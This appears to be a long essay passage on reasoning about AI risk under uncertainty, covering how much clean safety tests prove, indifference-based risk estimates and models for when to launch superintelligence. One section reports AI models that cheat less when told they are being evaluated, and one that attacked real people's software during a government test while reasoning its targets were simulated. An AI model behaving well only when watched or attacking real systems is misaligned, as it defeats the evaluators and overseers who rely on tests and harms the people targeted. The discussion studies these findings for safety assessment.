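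*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people must take it seriously. Its main comparison is with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when even doing nothing is a choice. An obvious objection is that this principle would let someone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

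Neither side can settle the question by demanding strict proof. The only conclusive proof that AI could end humanity would be the event itself. Nobody has proved that stopping AI development is safe, since it would leave people exposed to the dangers that AI might have helped with and to the AI models already in use.

The advice to "keep to the default" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people should keep doing what they have been doing, or that they should try to keep the world as it has been. With most old practices the two go together, and long experience is a good reason to carry on. AI is different, because developers who carry on as before will soon be building systems that nobody has any experience with. Cowen denies that anyone can keep the world as it has been, and he may well be right. But that wouldn't give the current pace of development any special standing over other paths.

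### What a clean test shows

Not finding a danger is evidence against it if the search would probably have found it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model has some dangerous tendency, and developers have a test that catches the tendency in half the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would catch 100 of them. The other 900 would pass, including 100 dangerous ones, so a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

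Now suppose the test catches the tendency only 5 percent of the time. It would find 10 of the 200 dangerous models, leaving 190 among 990 clean results. The probability of danger is still 19 percent. In general, if p is the probability of danger before the test and s is the chance that the test catches it, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

When nobody has looked, s is zero and the probability stays where it was. This was the trouble with the missing coronavirus studies.

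Repeating a test helps only if the second test can catch a dangerous model that the first one missed. A second clean result from an independent test of the better kind would lower the 11 percent to about 6. But if a dangerous model passed the first test because it recognised that it was being tested, it will probably pass the second for the same reason, and the figure stays at 11.

It is now a practical worry that models can recognise tests, because at least one seems to behave differently when it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous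 model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

By the formula, such a drop would make a clean test run weaker evidence. If the prior chance that a model cheats as often as Fable 5.2 did is 20 percent, one clean run lowers it to 14 percent when the model doesn't know it is being tested, but only to 19 percent when it does. More runs would help, but the tester has to know which of the two cheating rates applies.

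Developers don't always publish the information needed to work out which path is safer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

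Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, because a safe model has little reason to behave badly in a test, while a dangerous one may have a reason to behave well. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

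The most useful thing to know about a test is how much it misses. AISI estimated this for a cheating monitor by running it on examples that people had already identified, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Such monitors may come to miss more, because several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) doubts that observing AI systems in the laboratory can give certainty about how they will behave in other environments or interact with users and one another.

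A developer can also cite evidence beyond clean test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that the company's models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this judgment on an alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current ones. It also acknowledges as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Critics can examine each of these grounds, so this is not an argument from ignorance, whether or not its conclusion is right. Whether it is worth delaying a model to run better tests is a separate question, which depends on what would be lost by waiting.

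### Equal probabilities and how to divide the possibilities

When there is no evidence, many people fall back on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities if nothing favours one over another. In the simple example, this principle gave orders A and B a 50 percent chance each. Alexander uses it when he says that someone who knows nothing about whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should put the chance at 50 percent.

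The answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Without the simple example's assumption that exactly one order ends well, there are several natural ways to spread the probabilities evenly, depending on which question one starts from. In the table, success is worth 100 and failure 0, as before.

| Starting question | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Both fail | Expected value of A or of B |
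|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four cases holds? | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50 |
| How many orders succeed: none, one or two? | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% | 50 |
| Does any order succeed? | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 33 |
| Does any order fail? | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 67 |

In the third row, for instance, "no" gets 50 percent, and the three ways the answer could be "yes" each get a third of the other 50 percent.

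The division hardly matters while A and B are the only options, because they tie in every row, but it does matter once there is a third. Suppose people could give up both technologies and have a safe but poorer future worth 40. Someone who starts from the four cases should then go ahead with A or B, while someone who starts by asking whether any order succeeds should give up both, even though neither person has any evidence.

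Alexander made nearly the same objection to counting scenarios, and it also limits his own use of 50 percent. The figure seems reasonable for bloxors because nobody knows what the words mean, so we can't divide the possibilities further. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will rule over everyone" and "AI will leave everyone alone" can't all have a 50 percent chance. Once we understand a claim well enough to see its alternatives, we need a reason to divide them one way rather than another, and we have to defend 50 percent as much as any other number.

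The choice between A and B can matter even when nobody can tell which is safer. They have equal expected value, so nobody has a reason yet to prefer either. But the table also shows a chance of between 33 and 50 percent that only one of them succeeds, and in that case the choice determines whether the outcome is success or failure.

### Indifference across layers of safety

The same difficulty affects published estimates of AI risk. Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough to save humanity:

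- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans research into such AI;
- the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of doing so.

AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. The probability that all four fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

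Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily this number changes. People may well need AI to oversee very powerful AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. So Grossi divides oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has already failed, the first kind can't work. Indifference between the two kinds then gives oversight a 25 percent chance instead of 50. Further divisions change the result again:

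| How the possibilities are divided | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|
| Four layers at 50% each | 6.25% |
| Oversight divided into methods with and without aligned AI | 9.4% |
| Oversight divided into three, with methods that rely on a ban | 10.4% |
| Four layers and one for unknown ways to survive | 3.1% |
| Four layers and four unknown ways to survive | 0.39% |

The highest figure is almost 27 times the lowest. Some of that difference is justified, because oversight may depend on alignment, and anyone who had missed this should raise their estimate. But we have no reason to count two kinds of oversight rather than five, or four unknown ways to survive rather than none. Grossi, who admits that the principle of indifference is controversial, concludes that because nobody can put a sensible number on the unknown ways to survive, there is probably no sensible number or range for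 the total either. Any estimate of the total has to assume something about the unknowns.

The layers may also affect one another. Grossi gives the example of nuclear power, where research lost funding after accidents such as Chernobyl, and arguably we still run older, less safe reactors as a result. Similarly, an attempt to ban powerful AI might deprive safety research of funding and then fail, leaving people to face the AI with outdated methods of control. A ban that continued to fund safety research would reduce this danger, but adding a ban to the other layers doesn't necessarily lower the overall risk.

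### Simple and complex cluelessness

Dividing the possibilities is hard even for a single outcome, and an act's consequences go on indefinitely. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that even a small act changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are born, and that the effects spread for centuries. Any good we can foresee is a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that we are mostly clueless about consequences, meaning we have no good reason to think one act's total consequences better than another's.

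Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 by separating two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cases, every story about hidden effects has an equally plausible opposite. Helping someone across the road might lead through a chain of accidents to the birth of a tyrant, but walking past might do so just as easily. Greaves thinks it reasonable to let such possibilities cancel out and decide by the foreseeable good. This is a limited use of the principle of indifference, and it avoids the problem of how to divide up the possibilities because the two acts are alike in every relevant respect. In complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Because these reasons aren't matching opposites, we have no grounds for cancelling them.

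Choosing between two equally good engineers is a simple case for a laboratory, even though the choice may eventually change the course of AI. Most choices between development paths are complex. An early push for brain emulation might produce careful researchers who make AI safe, or it might produce brain-inspired AI, and these possibilities have different causes. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites the foundation Open Philanthropy, which supported OpenAI with millions of dollars at an early stage and may thereby have increased the risk of extinction. The post adds that even preventing extinction might allow people to spread factory farming through space.

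One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine one option becoming slightly better. If A and B are equally good bets, a small extra benefit from A should settle the choice. In complex cases it usually doesn't. Someone torn between developing emulation first and AI first would still be torn if emulation became a million dollars cheaper.

The post recommends spreading effort over several causes, including some outside AI. A reader pointed out that giving safety work some support makes sense if the author thinks it is slightly more likely to help than to harm. But if the author has no definite view of the odds, there is no more reason to support safety work a little than to oppose it a little. The author agreed, and suggested acts with shorter chains of consequences, such as caring for one's family or for local animals, but admitted that these have distant consequences too. Nor can anyone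 avoid choosing a path for AI by doing something else, because development goes on in the meantime.

### Ranges of probability

People who find a single number too precise can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25 and 50 percent, rather than at 40 percent. This means the evaluator considers it at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one. The paper also recommends that evaluators describe the knowledge behind such a range and how strong that knowledge is.

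Giving a range of probabilities is different from being unsure which of several probabilities is right. Suppose someone thinks AI carries either a 1 percent or a 99 percent risk, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be, and considers the two equally likely. For a single choice, that person can use the average, 50 percent. Someone who gives a range declines to say how likely the different values are, so the values can't be averaged.

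Ranges also explain why a small improvement often fails to settle a hard choice. Suppose order A has a 30 to 60 percent chance of success, and order B a 35 to 55 percent chance. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, their expected values have the same ranges as these percentages. Adding 1 to A's expected value would still leave the ranges overlapping. If B's chance were instead between 65 and 80 percent, B's lowest expected value would exceed A's highest, and nobody would need a more exact figure. When the ranges overlap, choosing requires a further rule, such as judging each option by its worst value.

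No range covers possibilities that nobody has thought of. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) separates these omissions from uncertainty about quantities that an analyst has already included. Analysts who vary a model's inputs or average over several models are still working within a set of possibilities that somebody chose. Widening a range from 25–50 percent to 10–70 percent may be more honest, but it doesn't add a missing possibility. The practical response is to keep looking for omissions and to prefer plans that people can change when they find one.

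### Is delay a neutral default?

Many people regard delay as the cautious choice when nobody knows what a powerful AI would want. The usual argument is that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, whereas a delay would only postpone it, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait.

Some utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the well-being of everyone affected, object that this treats AI like an asteroid. An asteroid might leave nothing behind, but an AI that replaced humanity could build its own civilisation. If its members had experiences or preferences that matter morally, their lives would count too. Nobody knows whether such a civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, and these utilitarians think that assuming it would be worse favours our own species without argument. Delay might also entrench human values that are worse than those AI would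 have had. They conclude that ignorance supports delay no more than acceleration. They also warn against committing to a pause because the odds seem to be 51 to 49 in its favour, when the next argument might reverse them. They would rather look at effects that are easier to foresee, such as the medical advances that people alive today would miss.

The objection is right that delay has to be justified like any other option. It doesn't assume that human extinction would be fine, and its defenders agree that extinction would be a disaster for the people who died. But there are good replies to the claim that the two possibilities balance.

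One reply appeals to what people value now. Later generations of humans will disagree with us about many things, but they will share our biology and much of our culture. An AI need not share either, so a world arranged to suit it is likely to be worse by our standards. Defenders of the objection answer that developers train AI on human writing, which makes its values far from random, and that "our standards" may mean those of living people or those of the whole species over time. Both points are fair and make the gap between human and AI values harder to estimate, but they don't show that it is small.

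The other reply is that, as with other ways of dividing possibilities, "better" and "worse" don't get equal chances just because there are two of them. Even if the chances were equal, the two futures could still differ in average value. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and there is a 50 percent chance that AIs have no experiences or preferences that matter morally, in which case a future containing only AIs is worth 0. The AI future would then have to be worth 200 if AIs do matter for its average to reach 100. It might be worth that much, since there could be far more AIs than humans, and they might live much better lives. But someone who says so is making a definite claim about AI minds, and can't support it by appealing to ignorance.

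The warning about odds of 51 to 49 also applies to acceleration. If the next argument might reverse our view, we should avoid commitments we can't undo, and governments can end a pause more easily than they can take back a superintelligence. But a long pause could become permanent, and a pause that entrenched bad values might also be hard to reverse, so this argument supports a short pause more strongly than a long one.

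## Computing expected value: launch now or wait

McAleese compares the safety gained by waiting a year with the added exposure to other dangers. People can also use this comparison to choose when to launch a superintelligence. If they put a number on each side, they can find the best time with a short calculation. Their answers range from "now" to "in several decades", largely because they disagree about which deaths to count against waiting.

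### The basic timing rule

The simplest timing model weighs one state risk against one step risk. Binder published it in 2021, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance of a catastrophe while people wait. Let p be the chance that a launch causes a catastrophe, and suppose safety work lowers p at a steady proportional rate r. If the launch risk starts at p₀, it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so the chance that all goes well is

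e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

To find the best t, compare launching now with launching after a very short delay dt. The delay lowers the launch risk by rp dt. It also adds a chance m dt that a catastrophe happens first, but that costs something only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting is therefore better as long as rp is larger than m(1 − p). The two are equal when

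p = m / (m + r)

and that is the moment to launch. If the risk is already at or below this level, people should launch at once.

Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk, and safety work reduces it at a rate of 10 percent a year. The answer then depends on the background hazard:

| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
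| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | none |

A hazard of 0.1 percent a year might represent the risk of human extinction from other causes. At that rate, launching today gives an 80 percent chance of a good outcome, and waiting 30 years gives 96 percent. A hazard of 2.5 percent a year roughly matches ordinary mortality, if people now alive have 40 years left on average. Someone facing that hazard has an 80 percent chance of living to see a good outcome if the launch is today, but 47 percent if it is in 30 years.

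The exact launch date matters less than it seems from the table. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, launching after 20 or 40 years instead of 30 lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, while launching today lowers it by 16 points.

The rule has odd consequences. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so people should launch at once however dangerous the system is, because a constant background hazard would eventually bring catastrophe anyway. The rule also implies that people who fear for their own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of 9 percent, while humanity as a whole, facing a 0.1 percent yearly chance, should wait until the risk is 1 percent. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 8 percent could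 then do harm by leading that government to launch.

The value of m may not be fixed either. AI models already in use may add to it, and a state risk of 1 percent a month would raise the threshold to about 55 percent. That would be a strong reason to hurry only if launching a superintelligence were the only way to end the danger, but developers could also withdraw the dangerous models.

The rule greatly simplifies the decision. It treats the launch as a single event that either causes a catastrophe or permanently ends the background hazard. It assumes that all good outcomes are equally good, that no outcome is worse than extinction, and that the years before the launch have no value of their own. It also assumes that people choose the launch date in advance and learn nothing while they wait. Bostrom relaxes some of these assumptions, and later versions of his model let safety progress vary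 by stage and add safety tests.

### Launch or never

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in the paper, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the main drawback of waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes, about 170,000 of them every day. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. An impersonal view also counts all future people, including those who may never exist, so the main drawback of waiting is the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime.

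His simplest model has two options, launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

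(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below about 97 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

The threshold is high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good. The threshold applies to x, the risk of extinction, which may be smaller than the risk of misalignment. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so he would set the highest tolerable risk of misalignment above the threshold for x.

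One reader challenged a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could also be the fraction of people who die. In that case the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous. But the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97 percent chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

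Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. He also denied that the model shows a 97 percent risk to be "acceptable", although the paper's table of thresholds has that word in its title. He said the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that he added the later models because so much else matters. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should quote the 97 percent figure as a risk worth taking.

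### Waiting for safety to improve

Bostrom's next model lets people choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The launch risk falls at rate r, as in Binder's model. The expected number of remaining years of life is

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400. The total is highest when the launch risk has fallen to

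p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

As m₁ approaches zero, this becomes Binder's m/(m + r). Bostrom has in effect used Binder's rule with ordinary mortality as the background hazard. The best delays are then as follows:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | 17 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
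| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms it.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Suppose a system has a 50 percent risk today. If safety work lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, waiting a year reduces it by only half a percentage point, to 49.5 percent. About 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and half of them would have lived to enjoy a successful launch, so the delay loses more than it gains. If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the first year gains five points, and waiting remains worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk is below 19 percent. If it lowers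 the risk by 90 percent a year, the risk is 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two, so further waiting soon gains little. The longest delays are justified at intermediate rates, where each year of work reduces the risk enough to be worth the wait, but it takes many years to bring the risk down.

Another reader complained that 1,400 years is arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have made immediate launch the answer almost everywhere. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even if the risk is high. But he denied that longer lives would have this effect in his fuller models, and they don't have it in the basic timing model either. At a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, replacing 1,400 years with an unlimited lifespan shortens the best delay from eight months to five. Once the lifespan is very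 long, extending it further hardly changes the best delay, which then depends on people's chance of living to receive those extra years.

The death rate before the launch matters much more, and it differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years for that 20 percent risk to fall. Someone with 10 years left should want to launch at once even if the risk were nearly 50 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy giving extra weight to those who are worst off would favor an earlier date. He considers the view that living much past 70 adds little because a person has by then had a full life, which would favor a later date. He rejects it because illness and loneliness are most of what makes extra years unattractive in old age, and he supposes superintelligence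 could cure both.

These calculations assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only a few thousand billionaires got it, as one reader suggested, average life expectancy would barely change, so the case for accepting a large risk would fail. Bostrom mentions that some countries and people might benefit more than others but leaves that question out of the paper.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

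The basic model gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. In the launch-or-never model, discounting alone would lower the threshold from 97 percent to 44 percent.

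Discounting therefore favours waiting, and Bostrom's other adjustments partly offset it. He supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which favours launching sooner. He then allows for diminishing returns, so ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. This favours caution. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

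| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | now | 14 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| With life twice as good | now | 6.7 years | now | 27 years |
| With diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

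Bostrom says that such changes shift the answer, but that the best delays still tend to be modest. That holds fairly well if safety improves by 10 percent a year or more. If it improves by 1 percent a year, the answer for a 50 percent risk ranges from launching now to waiting 29 years.

Better lives can shorten the delay only up to a point. However wonderful life after the launch would be, people should still wait if the risk is above

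(m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

where ρ is the discount rate. With 3 percent discounting and safety improving by 10 percent a year, this ceiling is about 34 percent. Someone who expects paradise should still be careful not to miss it. Without discounting, the ceiling is Binder's threshold again. The formula also shows why impatience can work in either direction. When a launch mainly offers longer lives, discounting makes the extra centuries less valuable and favours waiting. When it offers much better lives, impatient people want them sooner, and discounting favours haste.

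The risk at launch is high even after the best delay. With all the adjustments and safety improving by 10 percent a year, people who start from a risk of 50 or 80 percent should launch when the risk has fallen to about 21 percent. If safety improves by 50 percent a year, they should launch when it has fallen to about 4 percent.

To model diminishing returns from longer life, Bostrom uses a curve that health economists have fitted to people's choices about length of life. On this curve, a person would refuse a gamble with an even chance of dying immediately or living twice as many years, but would accept it if the prize were a little over two and a half times as many. Many people would probably refuse that too. The curve is based on choices about ordinary lifespans, since nobody has had to make a real choice about living for centuries.

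### People who do not exist yet

Much of Bostrom's result depends on the person-affecting view. With a launch risk of 20 percent falling by 10 percent a year, Binder's rule gives no delay if the background hazard is ordinary mortality, and a delay of 30 years if it is a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. In the 2026 paper, he leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

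In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even people who already exist want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel, and that AI might help people understand the world. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. Unlike concern for children, that wish has no obvious counterpart that favours hurrying.

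Another critic called the person-affecting view a terrible basis for public decisions. The critic argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked humanity's survival on any slim hope of living forever, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a whole. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated and plausible ethics, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also said that governments behave more as if they served living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction.

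The critic is right about that difference, and one reader calculated its effect. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk would drop from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years, and many grew by 10 to 20. If people would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case, although waiting achieves nothing where safety does not improve.

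It is less clear how much people would actually give up. A defender of Bostrom's approach argued that people show little concern for the distant future in how they save, vote or have children, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest terms. The defender also objected that under impersonal views, people now alive hardly count because possible future people are so numerous. One can accept this objection and still give future people some weight. The reader's calculation requires only that people give up a tenth of a very long life.

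### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's results also depend on the assumption that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, his formula gives a best delay of eight months if people's remaining life expectancy is 40 years. If better medicine raised that expectancy to 80 years, the best delay would be about six and a half years. At 200 years, it would be nearly 16 years.

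Bostrom agrees with the principle. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90 percent, for example, he says it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because waiting that long would then carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does today. In a version of his model where mortality before the launch falls to the level he expects afterwards, the best delays are longer, though not dramatically so at a 3 percent discount rate.

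One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom analyses safety progress in detail but shows the effect of longer lives only as a separate scenario, so the chance of a breakthrough is in effect zero in his main tables. Others proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. One of them noted that someone willing to gamble on superintelligence for a longer life could gamble on cryonics without endangering anybody else.

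Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline. But he pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, that longevity research has been slow so far, and that new treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he sees as a reason to start any pause as late as possible. These are good reasons not to count on a breakthrough, but they don't justify leaving the possibility out of the main calculation. Even a moderate chance of a breakthrough would favour waiting somewhat longer.

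### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks a related question about money instead of years of life. If advanced AI makes the economy grow at a rate g, but each year of using it carries a chance δ of human extinction, how long should people use it?

Using AI for another year is worth the risk as long as δ × v is smaller than g, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction from AI and g is the yearly growth it brings. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less, so v rises. They should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 if AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

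How much richer people must become before v reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and at higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Curvature | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
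|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Economists commonly use values in this range, yet the best choice varies from a 2 percent to a 33 percent chance of ending humanity, depending on the value used. The results differ so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and Jones's other figures, an American's well-being is 6 today and could not exceed 7 even with infinite wealth, so that person should not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction for any amount of money. With log utility there is no limit, and a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk.

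The answer is just as sensitive to the risk itself. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all under any of the three assumptions. Jones says that both risk figures are made up. Since nobody can tell a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one, the model can't settle whether to use AI for 40 years or not at all. It is more useful for showing what people who argue from economic growth have to assume. To accept a large risk of extinction in return for wealth, they must believe that very rich people still gain a lot from becoming richer.

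Jones makes an exception for AI that saves lives. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but a lower death rate is the same kind of benefit as a lower risk of extinction, so the two can be traded directly. If AI greatly reduced mortality, even people with highly curved utility functions could reasonably accept large risks. Bostrom's thresholds are much higher than most of Jones's because they come almost entirely from longer lives rather than greater wealth.

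In Jones's simple model, the yearly risk never falls, so waiting for safer AI is not an option. Houlden's post *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends the model to cover pauses. A 2025 update to the post reports that the code behind its table of best pauses had found local optima instead of global ones. With the error corrected, a pause is best in some cases.

### The optimizer's curse

All these models need inputs that nobody has measured, including today's launch risk and the rate at which safety improves. Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on his exact numbers, because the models are meant to illustrate general patterns. That is fair for patterns that hold over a wide range of inputs, such as early launch under both slow and fast progress. But anyone using such a model to choose between real options needs specific numbers, and errors in those numbers distort the choice in a predictable direction.

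Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated as well as options that are good.

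Suppose three development paths all carry a 20 percent risk, and analysts' estimates typically miss by five percentage points in either direction. The lowest of the three estimates will then be about 16 percent on average. If the analysts compare ten such paths, the lowest will be about 12 percent. Comparing more paths makes the one with the lowest estimate look safer, even though all of them are equally dangerous. The effect is smaller when the options really differ a lot, because the one that looks best then usually is the best. Smith and Winkler found this again in a 2007 *Correction* to some of their own figures.

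The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, and to move unreliable estimates further. If the true risks of different paths vary around 20 percent with a standard deviation of s, and the errors in an estimate have a standard deviation of e, the estimate should keep only a fraction

s² / (s² + e²)

of its distance from 20 percent. Take s to be five points. Analysts have studied one path closely and put its risk at 15 percent, with an error of about two points. They have barely studied another and put its risk at 12 percent, with an error of about ten. The first estimate keeps 86 percent of its distance from 20 and becomes 15.7 percent. The second keeps only 20 percent and becomes 18.4. The path that looked safer now looks more dangerous.

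If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the correction doesn't change their order. It can still change the decision, because the best path may no longer look better than waiting. Choosing the starting point is the hard part. Twenty percent seems reasonable only if it comes from comparable cases, and people disagree about which cases are comparable to superintelligence.

The curse does not affect a comparison of launch dates in the way it affects a comparison of many separate paths, because an error in the estimate of today's launch risk affects every date in the same direction. But the curse returns if developers keep estimating the risk and launch as soon as one estimate falls below their threshold, because that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. Developers can allow for this by averaging their estimates over time or setting a stricter threshold, though either will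 usually delay the launch.

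## When it pays to wait and learn

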